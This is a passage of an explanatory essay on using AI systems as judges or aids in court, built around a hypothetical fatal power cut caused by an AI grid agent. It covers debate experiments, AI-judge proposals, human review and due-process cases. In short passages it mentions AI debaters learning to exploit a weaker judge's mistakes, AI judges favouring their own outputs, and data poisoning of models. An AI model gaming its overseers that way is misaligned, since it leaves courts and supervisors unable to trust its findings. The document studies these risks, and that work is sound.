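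Human judges made 507 decisions across five experiments. In the main comparison, they chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent after it. An increase that large would happen by chance only about 3 times in 100. A single consultant did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Weighted voting was the best method for groups of human judges, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right, so a court could treat a verdict with more suspicion when its judges are unsure.

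AI judges gained much less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could have been chance. Adding more AI judges did not improve results significantly. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered members switched answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In more diverse panels, they switched more often when they were wrong, which gives some support to the way courts select juries from the whole population.

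Carro and colleagues see debate as a promising way for people to oversee more capable AI. Their results with human judges point that way, but are far from good enough for a court. The judges chose correctly between two statements 57.6 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, could easily have been chance. These judges were laypeople who read 600 words at most. A court judge who had a week, could ask questions and could inspect the records might do much better, but nobody has tested this yet.

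Better debaters will not necessarily help. Carro and colleagues cite work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four kinds of oversight, including debate, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised AI system became stronger.

### When there is no answer to check against

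These experiments all used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count mistakes. Many legal questions are more like judging whether an experiment is well designed. Elasky and colleagues give experimental design as an example of work that is hard to check with a program, and they leave open whether a critic would help a weaker judge there. AI systems already rate one another's work in such fields during training. In earlier research that the paper cites, strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, but they also tended to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions, and answers they had written themselves. An AI judge with those habits might prefer the longer legal brief, or one drafted by a copy of itself.

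AI systems have proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, where a checker can reject every wrong proof. No such checker exists for arguments about negligence, so an AI system's success in mathematics is poor evidence that it can recognise a good one.

Human preferences can be wrong, and a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right. But a court could not tell when the model was right, which is the problem with relying on one AI system to evaluate another in such cases.

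### Which legal questions resemble a computation

A legal question resembles a computation when the parties can agree beforehand on what would count as the right answer. Courts could use certificates or refereed delegation to decide how much tax a company owes under a fixed formula, whether a set of trades exceeded a legal limit, or whether a log has changed since a certain date. In the grid case, courts could use the same methods to decide whether, under an agreed model of the grid, shedding 70 MW would have prevented the blackout.

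Questions about past events are harder to check this way. No calculation can prove how cold it was in Mill or whether an engineer saw a warning. But these questions have true answers, and a debate may help the judge find the relevant record or witness.

Reasonableness is different because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about it. Suppose the family and the operator agree on how many people each plan would have left without power and on every risk to their health. The family may say that no reasonable operator would put a ventilator user at risk to spare 10,000 other people a cold half-hour. The operator may disagree. Neither has made a mistake that 30 rounds of questions could uncover. They disagree about the weights, just as they might have disagreed about the 3 and the 2. Disputes about good faith, proportionality and a child's best interests are often like this.

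One way to test reasonableness might be to ask an AI system to predict what judges or juries would decide and compare its predictions with past verdicts. This would give the system a track record, and it might work well for common disputes such as minor car accidents. But predicting a verdict accurately does not justify it, and past verdicts may repeat old prejudices. They also offer little help with new kinds of conduct. For example, no jury has yet decided how much risk an AI agent may impose on one patient to maintain a region's power supply.

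## Letting an AI system decide the case

If an AI system could predict verdicts well, someone would suggest letting it decide cases. The grid case seems suited to this, because a second AI system at least as capable as the agent might follow reasoning that no engineer can, and it could read ten million log entries in an afternoon. In *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, Chesterman (2022) asks how far AI systems might help solve the legal problems they create. He notes that China is among the leaders in using AI systems in court, although it has some of the least developed rules on what they may do.

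Even if the second system understood the first, the family would understand neither. They would have lost a relative to one opaque decision and would then receive an opaque judgment about it. They would need some reason to trust that judgment without understanding it.

### Volokh's test for an AI judge

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that people should judge an AI judge by what it produces and ignore how it works. He proposes a competition in which a computer and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing which came from the computer. The computer passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It does not have to match the best, because the court system could not hire only the best people. But an AI candidate for a supreme court would have to match experienced appeal judges.

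For questions of law, the panel would consist of retired judges, and the winner would be whoever persuaded them most often. Volokh would have them judge persuasiveness rather than correctness because people disagree about which legal answers are correct, and one person may find several answers defensible, but a retired judge can still say whether an opinion was convincing. To decide a case, the AI system would write the best opinion it could for each possible outcome and adopt the one it estimated to be most persuasive.

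An experiment on law teaching came fairly close to this design. In Salinas et al. (2026), law professors compared answers to students' questions without knowing whether an AI system or another professor had written them. Stanford University (2026) reports that 16 professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons, all about contract law, and rated the AI answers significantly higher. They flagged 3.53 per cent of the AI answers as harmful, against 12.06 per cent of the professors' answers. The result is impressive, but unlike a court's decision, an answer to a student has no losing side and nobody enforces it.

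One objection is that a wrong opinion can be persuasive. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation by skilled lawyers. That experience is less reassuring when the opinions come from an AI system. Human lawyers write one brief at a time, but the system can write thousands of opinions and keep the one most likely to win. This process rewards any mistake the panel tends to overlook, much as training against a weaker judge did for AI debaters.

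The test also works least well for findings of fact about an agent's reasoning, where an AI judge would be most useful. If the AI judge wrote that the agent had noticed the odd temperature reading and ignored it, the retired judges could tell whether the explanation was clear and well argued, but not whether it was true. Volokh proposes a different test for findings of fact, in which the contestants study recorded testimony and documents from cases where the organisers already know the truth. That test would suit the grid case much better, and engineers could run it on the same simulated power cuts they used for the forensic program.

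### Objections to even a perfect AI judge

Some critics would reject an AI judge however well it performed. In *Some Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence*, Doug Jones, an arbitrator who also sits on Singapore's international commercial court, imagines a system that always gives the same legal answers a human would. Jones argues that it still should not replace judges, because a judgment is an act as well as a piece of text. An apology loses its force if the person who accepted it learns that a phone sent it by mistake. In the same way, a court order justifies using state power because it expresses society's intention through a judge.

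The comparison is weaker for routine orders. Nobody at a tax office forms an intention about each automatic late-payment penalty, yet the penalties bind people because a legislature intended the scheme. A legislature could authorise an AI judge's orders in the same way. Jones's argument is more convincing when a court sends someone to prison, since many people would expect somebody to have decided to imprison that particular person.

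Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even if an AI system accurately predicted what a good human judge would decide, the prediction would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, which would not justify the ruling to the losing side. Paar (2026) claims more broadly that AI lacks all the core abilities judging requires: the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them, and the ability to justify the result. The claim about social skills is plausible for a trial with frightened or evasive witnesses, but the one about legal skills is harder to defend as a general claim, given how well recent models apply clear rules.

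Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examines whether people have a right to keep machines out of decisions about them. Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the whole population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for properly reasoned and individual decisions, and harm to others. Huq concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" (roughly, a decision from a system that its makers have properly tested and adjusted for accuracy, privacy and discrimination).

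This answer is sensible for the predictive tools that Huq mainly discusses. If a system predicts that a defendant will miss a court date, someone can later check whether the defendant turned up. But no later event will show whether cutting off Mill was reasonable, so it is unclear what a system deciding that question should be calibrated against.

### How AI judges compare with human ones

Experiments on AI judges have mostly examined how closely they follow the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already tested on 31 American federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The opposite was true of the federal judges,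 while law students had behaved much like GPT-4o.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model act more like the judges. They asked it to predict a panel's ruling and even told it to take sympathy into account. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This account comes from *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited.

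Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeated with AI models an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. In the test case, a car accident had happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and a court in Wyoming or South Dakota had to decide which state's law applied. One court had to use a fixed rule and the other a more flexible standard. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, but the judges and some other models did not.

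Posner doubts that this makes the models better judges. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students are also rigid about rules and asked whether anyone would want them on the bench. The models learned from the formal reasoning in published opinions, which Posner calls the "official story" of the law and which may differ from what actually led the judges to their decisions. In a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

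The experiments cannot show whether the judges were being wise or careless. Under a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the most obvious reading may be using discretion that the law allows. But a judge who is more lenient to a war criminal because he is likeable may also be swayed by how he dresses. People who plan their affairs around a rule also have good reason to want courts to follow it. Applying a rule rigidly is most useful when the rule is clear. "Reasonable care" is not a clear rule, so the accident experiment is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would decide the family's negligence claim.

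*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. This is an advantage for defendants, whose sentences should not depend on which judge they get. But sentences can be consistent and still wrong, as they would be if a model gave everyone two years too many.

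This consistency may also disappear when someone rewords the question. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (December 2025), Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each in 2,000 wordings, and the answers changed with the wording. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) likewise found that changing the format of a question about legal interpretation could produce very different conclusions, and that the models' answers correlated only weakly or moderately with people's. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Sobel, Grimmelmann and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit to interpret contracts and statutes in court.

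Part of this instability may come from how researchers score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that rigid scoring often marked an answer wrong because it used a synonym, and that the models looked much steadier when another model marked the answers. The scoring method matters less when a change of wording flips a plain yes or no. In court, the parties choose the wording. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new wording of a brief has an independent 10 per cent chance of changing the AI judge's decision. A lawyer who can test 20 wordings on a copy of the system has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that changes the decision (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

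None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra may well be steadier than the models Choi tested, but a court should see the same tests repeated on the exact version it plans to use.

### From research assistant to final judge

Courts can give an AI system part of the work without giving it the whole case. The table shows five degrees of delegation.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What the judge still does |
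|---|---|---|
| Research | Finds and summarises law and evidence | Reads the important sources and decides |
| Draft | Writes up a result the judge has chosen | Chooses the result and corrects the text |
| Recommendation | Proposes a result, with an opinion supporting it | Accepts or rejects the proposal |
| Decision with appeal | Decides the case | Hears the losers who appeal |
| Final decision | Decides the case for good | Nothing |

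The biggest change comes when the AI system moves from writing drafts to making recommendations, because the judge then starts from the system's answer instead of deciding the case before asking for a draft. Once judges had adopted the system's recommendations consistently enough, Volokh would promote it to decision-maker, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner.

Judges already commonly use AI for research. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most American federal judges use AI tools in some way. One appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge disclosed this in the ruling, though the answer did not decide the case. In Colombia, a judge used ChatGPT in a 2023 ruling on whether an autistic child had to pay medical fees. The country's Constitutional Court accepted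 this in 2024 because the judge had reached the decision before consulting the program, but said that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning.

Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute, has moved faster. Volokh suggested trying out AI judges there. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. Both parties have to agree to use it. The system analyses the claims and drafts a decision, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing it, so the AI's decision is still a recommendation. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* profiles Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now works on the project. She used to review complaints that lower courts had ignored key evidence. An AI system would also make mistakes, but not because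 it lacked time to read its cases.

Other arbitration bodies are more cautious. In its 2024 guidelines, the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center tells arbitrators not to delegate any part of their personal mandate to an AI tool.

Most official rules for courts also stop short of letting the system decide. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI must not make decisions in place of judges, however advanced it becomes. The High Court of the Indian state of Kerala told its district courts in 2025 not to use AI tools to reach findings or judgments. Guidance in England and Wales makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. The EU's AI Act classes systems that help judges research or apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble reserves the final decision for humans. The delay to the Act's high-risk rules also applies to these systems. Volokh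 accepts that AI judges in the United States would probably require changes to the federal and state constitutions.

These rules are hard to enforce, because an outsider can rarely tell how much of a ruling the judge actually decided. Suing the judge will not help in the United States. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man claimed that a Nevada state judge had handed his case over to AI entirely. He argued that judicial immunity, the rule that protects judges from lawsuits over their official acts, did not apply because a ruling made by AI was not a judge's act and because such delegation lay outside the judge's jurisdiction. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reported in August 2026 that the federal judge Gloria Navarro had rejected both arguments. Navarro held that issuing a decision in a pending case is a normal part of a judge's job.

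The court in Navarro did not decide whether the judge had used AI or whether that would have been lawful. Immunity protects judges even when they act maliciously, so the ruling follows from ordinary law and is not an endorsement of AI judging. The man could still ask a higher court to overturn the decision, and a disciplinary body could investigate. But both would have to find out what had happened in the judge's office, and a judge who had copied an AI draft would have little reason to keep a record of it.

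### What a human signature adds

Nearly all these arrangements rely on a person to review the AI system's work. Albert and Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, want the law to require such oversight when a system makes judgments that its makers never programmed. They describe the person as the machine's conscience, because they think a machine has no ethical sense of its own. They also argue that a right to challenge the decision afterwards is no substitute for that oversight.

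Whether the reviewer reduces the number of mistakes is a separate matter. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 decisions and 40 of them are wrong. A judge reviews them all, catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overturns 2 per cent of the 960 right ones. (These figures are invented.) The number of wrong decisions after the review is

40 × 0.7 + 960 × 0.02 = 28 + 19 = 47

The judge has corrected 12 mistakes and introduced 19. A judge who overturns 2 per cent of the right decisions would have to catch more than 48 per cent of the wrong ones to correct more mistakes than they introduce.

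Review gets harder to justify as the system improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong, a judge who caught all 10 but overturned 2 per cent of the correct drafts would leave about 20 wrong decisions, twice as many as without review.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but some are much more serious than others. A judge's review may be worthwhile if it misses small errors in damages but keeps an innocent person out of prison. Courts can also focus the judge's time on the drafts most likely to be wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the system marks the 100 drafts it rates as least certain, and these include 25 of the 40 wrong ones. With more time for each, the judge catches 60 per cent of those 25 and still overturns 2 per cent of the 75 right ones. About 27 decisions would then be wrong. This depends on how well the system's ratings identify likely errors,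 which the court would have to test.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants in total, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants, including the civil servants in the last experiment, did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This does not show that they checked the advice properly, since they may have trusted both advisers too much.

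Some reviewers do notice bad advice. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an American child-protection hotline where a technical fault had made the risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They had spoken to the callers and could look up other records, so they could check the score against their own information. A judge who reads only a polished AI draft has no other information to check it against.

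Judges can also ignore a machine. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed their decisions at first but later drifted back towards their old habits. Ben Green reviewed 41 government policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He warns that requiring human review can make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame for its mistakes to the reviewer.

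A judge's signature on an AI-drafted decision at least identifies someone who has to answer for it. For the judge's review to improve the decision as well, the judge should form a provisional view from the evidence before reading the draft. The court should also slip some drafts with known mistakes in among the others and measure how many the judge catches. Both steps take time, and a court that uses AI mainly to save time will be tempted to skip them.

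### When the judge and the defendant share a model

Suppose the court's AI judge runs on the same model as the grid agent. The agent relied on a temperature reading even though it conflicted with neighbouring readings. If the model generally gives too little weight to such conflicts, the AI judge may look at the same readings and find the agent's choice reasonable.

The size of this effect depends on how closely the two systems' mistakes are related. If each is wrong with probability p, and their mistakes have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong about the same emergency is

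p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose the agent and the AI judge are each wrong about 10 per cent of emergencies. Both would be wrong in 1 per cent of emergencies if their mistakes were independent, but in 5.5 per cent if the correlation were 0.5. A good overall record for the AI judge would not reveal this problem, because its mistakes would be concentrated in the cases the agent also got wrong, and those are the most likely to reach court.

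Choosing another company's model helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Before using an AI judge on the grid case, a court should therefore test it on power cuts that the agent is known to have got wrong.

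An appeal from one copy of a model to another may only repeat the mistake. Human judges share blind spots too, especially if they went to the same schools and worked at the same firms, but a losing party can appeal to different people. Kolt also worries that legal doctrine could become centralised and brittle if AI systems produce much of it. A widely used model's mistaken reading of a statute could affect every court in the country at once, whereas a trial judge's mistake affects that judge's cases until a higher court corrects it.

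An AI judge may also have a conflict of interest. A human judge who owned shares in the grid agent's developer would normally have to step aside. If the developer had also trained the AI judge, the family would have equally good grounds to object. Curl, Henderson and colleagues argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (2025) that private interests shape all such models, which makes them unreliable guides even to what words mean. The government could build its own model instead, but it is often a party to lawsuits.

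Outsiders may also interfere with the system. Volokh thinks most of the theoretical objections can be answered, but he counts hacking and the exploitation of glitches among the most serious practical ones. At a panel described by Harvard Law School, one speaker cited research by Google computer scientists showing that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web addresses and filling them with misleading material.

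### Cases suited to an AI decision

Letting an AI system decide a case is easiest to defend when both sides have freely agreed to it. Two building firms that choose an AI arbitrator to settle a dispute over an unpaid invoice know what they are giving up, and each may prefer a quick answer to a perfect one. A customer who clicks "accept" on an electricity contract has not made that kind of choice, particularly if the company picked the system. Consent counts for more when people can still choose a human arbitrator at the same price after the dispute has begun.

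Whether an AI system should decide a case also depends on the stakes and on whether a mistake can be corrected. If a system wrongly refuses someone £50, the money can be paid later with interest, but nobody can give back a year in prison or a childhood spent in the wrong home. An appeal can reverse a decision only if someone brings it, and few people will pay a lawyer to recover £50, so the court should review a random sample of decisions as well as those that people challenge.

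Finally, somebody should be able to check the answer. Any claimant can redo a calculation that uses a published formula, but when an AI system decides what was reasonable, a hidden bias towards one side could look like ordinary judgement.

The power cut in Mill could produce both sorts of dispute. Suppose the operator had promised £50 to every home that lost power for more than 20 minutes. An AI system could settle all 30,000 claims in a day by checking each address against the meter records, and a resident who disagreed could ask a person to review the decision. The claim over the man's death meets almost none of these conditions. The family has not agreed to an AI judge, the loss is permanent, and the main dispute is about how much risk the operator was entitled to take with his life. A human judge should decide that claim, though an AI system could search the logs and suggest which reruns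 to try.

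## Giving reasons and leaving the loser a way to challenge

The judge who decides the claim over the man's death will have to write down why one side lost. Part of the decision will depend on the agent's choice of Mill, which the judge cannot explain.

Writing reasons constrains judges, who sometimes discover in the process that a conclusion does not hold up. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) describe the expectation that writing reasons makes judges deliberate more and follow the law more strictly, though they add that many decisions come with no reasons. Reasons also let the losers see why they lost, and they guide later cases. Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. If a judge holds an operator liable because it ignored two warnings about a sensor, the next operator that ignores two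 such warnings can expect the same result.

Finally, reasons make an appeal possible. The Supreme Court of Victoria (2017) explains that reasons let a reviewing court check whether a decision-maker considered everything required and nothing irrelevant. Inadequate reasons are themselves a ground of appeal in England, according to *The Duty to Give Reasoned Decisions* (2017).

Suppose the judge accepts the forensic program's conclusion that the sensor caused the power cut, and explains the decision by saying that the program identified the sensor. That reason hardly constrains the judge, who could have given it for any cause the program named. It also gives the developer nothing to dispute. Later courts would have to accept whatever the program concluded next, and an appeal court could check only that the judge had copied the answer correctly.

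Suppose instead that the judge accepts the conclusion because the program found the planted cause in 39 of 40 simulated power cuts in freezing weather, and because the developer had a chance to test it. To give these reasons, the judge had to ask how well the program works in freezing weather. The developer can challenge the simulations, later courts can apply the same requirement to other programs, and an appeal court can compare the tests with the night of the real power cut. But the loser still does not learn how the program reached its answer, so nobody can check its reasoning for a faulty step.

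### Jury verdicts without reasons

Courts have long enforced jury verdicts that come without reasons. Under Belgium's former law, jurors did not have to account for their verdict and had only to answer the question, "Are you inwardly convinced?" In 2003, Richard Taxquet and seven others went on trial in Liège for murdering a senior politician and trying to murder his partner. After more than two months, the jury answered 32 questions. Four were about whether Taxquet was guilty of each crime and whether it was premeditated. The jury answered yes to all four, and he received 20 years in prison.

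In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found Taxquet's jury trial unfair. It did not require jurors to give reasons, but it held that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Guidance from the presiding judge, precise questions and a right of appeal can make up for missing reasons. In an earlier French case, the jury had answered 768 questions, which the court considered precise enough. The four questions put to the jury about Taxquet had the same wording as those about the other defendants and mentioned no specific facts, so he could not tell what the jury thought he had done, or whether it had relied on an anonymous informer whom his lawyers could never question. He also had no ordinary right of appeal.

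The 768 questions showed which facts the French jurors' verdict depended on, though not how the jurors had reasoned. A court could do something similar in the grid case by answering in turn whether Mill's sensor was wrong, whether the error led the agent to cut off Mill, and whether the loss of power killed the man. If the claim rested on the sensor, a "no" to any of these questions would defeat it, and the family would know where it had lost. But if the judge answered only "yes" to the question about the agent, the developer would not know why the judge had believed the reruns.

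The same court was more forgiving in *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016). A mother had killed her five children, and the main dispute was whether she was responsible for her actions. The psychiatric experts first thought she was, but after new evidence emerged at the trial, they all agreed that a severe mental disturbance had made her incapable of controlling herself. The jury convicted her without explaining why it disagreed with them. The court found the trial fair by ten votes to seven, partly because the experts had called their view an informed opinion and not an absolute scientific truth.

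The seven judges in the minority had the stronger argument. The mother knew that the jury thought her responsible, but not why it had rejected the experts on the one question that mattered. If the judge in the grid case rejects the reruns, the family should at least learn what was wrong with them.

The court also relied on the sentencing judgment, which mentioned the mother's determination and cold-bloodedness. Professional judges had drafted it without taking part in the jury's deliberations on guilt. In Taxquet's case, Judge Sverre Erik Jebens had already doubted that such reasons reflect what jurors thought. The majority in *Lhermitte* answered that the judges had sat through the trial and could ask the jurors for their observations. A judge who adopts an AI system's finding and then writes the reasons is in a weaker position, because the system's account of its reasoning may not reflect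 how it reached the finding.

### Loomis and the secret risk score

In Wisconsin, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the secret commercial program that Rudin compared with a short list of rules. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited this rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

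Loomis argued that defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check a secret formula. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his history, such as how often police had arrested him, and argue that the scores were wrong. The court also rejected his objections that the scores described groups instead of individuals and took his sex into account.

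But it restricted how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the developer keeps the method secret;
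- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies raise the question of whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its developer did not design it for sentencing.

These warnings are fair, but they don't specify how much a judge should discount a score. The court wrote that it was in no position to evaluate the research, so it could hardly have supplied a figure. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, recalled that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," yet it had refused to let the program's maker file a brief.

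The requirement for independent reasons is also weaker than it looks. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. But nobody can check by rerunning the hearing without the score, as engineers can rerun the grid agent with one reading changed. The other reasons would have supported the sentence even if the score had influenced the judge.

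### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district rated its teachers with a program owned by the software company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. The district could decline to renew a teacher's contract because of low scores, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the computer code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that it would not simply correct a wrong score. It would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed everyone else's score.

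In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's urine samples no longer existed, and an appeals court had ruled that due process required giving the controllers a chance to run their own tests. The Houston judge held that the teachers likewise had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and let their due process claim go forward. The judge said that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that the proper remedy would be to overturn the district's policy.

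The teachers lost on their other claims. They argued, for example, that the scores measured teaching so badly that it was irrational to use them, but the judge held that the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The due process claim never reached a final ruling. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district settled, agreeing to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees.

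### Why the two cases came out differently

The cases differed mainly in how much depended on the score. Loomis's judge had other grounds for the sentence, whereas in Houston a low score was a ground for losing a job. The district argued that the score was only one factor, but the judge did not believe that a hearing officer would freely disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

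Loomis could also check the facts about himself. A Houston teacher's score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils across the state, which the teacher could not see. The teachers also had less to prove, because the district wanted to end the case before trial and they only had to show that there was a genuine dispute. Loomis was trying to overturn his sentence, and on some points he needed clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on something improper.

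These differences explain the results, but they do not justify protecting a teacher's job more than a defendant's liberty. A sensible rule for both cases would be that the more a decision depends on a score, the more the loser must be able to check the score. Under the Wisconsin ruling, judges applying this rule would still have to know, and admit, how much a score had influenced them.

The Houston ruling also protects people less than it appears to. The judge used "accuracy" to mean only that the program had calculated the score correctly from the right data. A teacher who could repeat the calculation might have had no grounds for complaint, even if nobody understood the method. The grid agent could pass that test, because the family's engineer can rerun the saved copy.

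The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017. Other courts have since given defendants more access. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court held that a defendant should have been able to see the full risk assessment used to set the terms of his probation. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence access to the source code of a DNA program, under a confidentiality order. The EU's 2025 ruling on credit scores entitles customers to a true explanation of the procedure but not to the algorithm.

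### Writing the grid judgment

Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, distinguishes two kinds of honesty in judges. The narrow kind forbids them to write anything they believe to be false or misleading, and the broader kind also requires them to disclose the weak points in their reasoning. The grid judge needs the broader kind, because "The court finds that the faulty sensor caused the power cut" may be true, but a reader could easily think that the judge knew how the sensor caused it.

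To prevent this, the judge can state separately what the court found itself, what it accepted from a tested source, what it presumed and what value judgments it made. The sample paragraph below is based on the invented rerun figures and two more invented facts, that the sensor was 5 degrees out and that the developer disobeyed an order to disclose some of its tests.

> We find that Mill's sensor read about 5 degrees too cold, based on neighbouring sensors' readings and the maintenance records. We accept that the faulty reading led the agent to cut off Mill. We cannot follow the agent's reasoning, and no witness could explain it, so we rely on reruns whose method both sides agreed beforehand. With the recorded reading, the agent cut off Mill in 940 of 1,000 runs, and with the corrected reading in 30. If the correction had made little difference, we would have rejected this part of the claim.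 We presume that the agent was defective, because its developer did not disclose its cold-weather tests as we ordered and has not rebutted the presumption. We do not know what those tests would have shown. We hold that the operator should have barred the agent from cutting off streets where people depend on medical equipment, even if more homes would sometimes lose power as a result. This is our judgement of what was reasonable, and no test could prove it.

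In Loomis's case, Abrahamson would similarly have required any judge who considers a risk score to discuss its strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record.

So much openness will probably encourage appeals, but it also directs them to specific points. The developer can dispute the estimate of the true temperature, and the operator can argue that protecting those streets would have put too many other people at risk.

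### What an appeal court can review

An appeal court should treat the parts of such a judgment differently.

| Part of the judgment | What the appeal court can review | How much it should defer |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the court | Whether the evidence supports the finding | A great deal, especially if the judge heard witnesses |
| Accepted from a tested source | Whether the tests were sound and resembled the case | Little on the tests, more on whether a witness was honest |
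| Presumed | Whether the legal conditions for the presumption existed, and whether the judge considered the evidence against it | Not at all on the conditions |
| Valued | Whether the judge applied the right standard and considered everything relevant | Some in an unusual case, little if the ruling will govern many others |

Appeal courts usually defer to the trial judge on facts because the trial judge saw and heard the witnesses. That reason mostly disappears when a finding comes from an opaque system, because the trial judge could not follow the system any better than the appeal judges can, and the appeal judges can read the same test results. If the trial judge had relied on the forensic program's overall success rate, for example, the appeal court could see from the full results how badly the program did in freezing weather, and should overturn the finding.

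The appeal court could also order new reruns, since a saved copy of the agent doesn't fade like a witness's memory. The preservation order should therefore last until the appeals are over. To stop a losing party from asking for reruns until it gets a favorable result, the court could require that party to identify a flaw in the original method first.

Value judgements need a different approach. As Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) points out, a vague word such as "reasonable" often doesn't settle a case, so the judge has to look beyond it. Two careful judges could disagree about whether to protect the streets with medical equipment. An appeal court should decide the question for everyone, because operators would not know how to program their agents if each trial judge settled it separately.

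### Reasons that are only a front

A judgment can contain pages of reasons that had nothing to do with the result. This is easiest to spot when the reasons only restate the system's output in legal language. If the forensic program identified the sensor as the most likely cause, a judge who writes that "on the balance of probabilities, the sensor was responsible" has added no reasoning to the program's finding.

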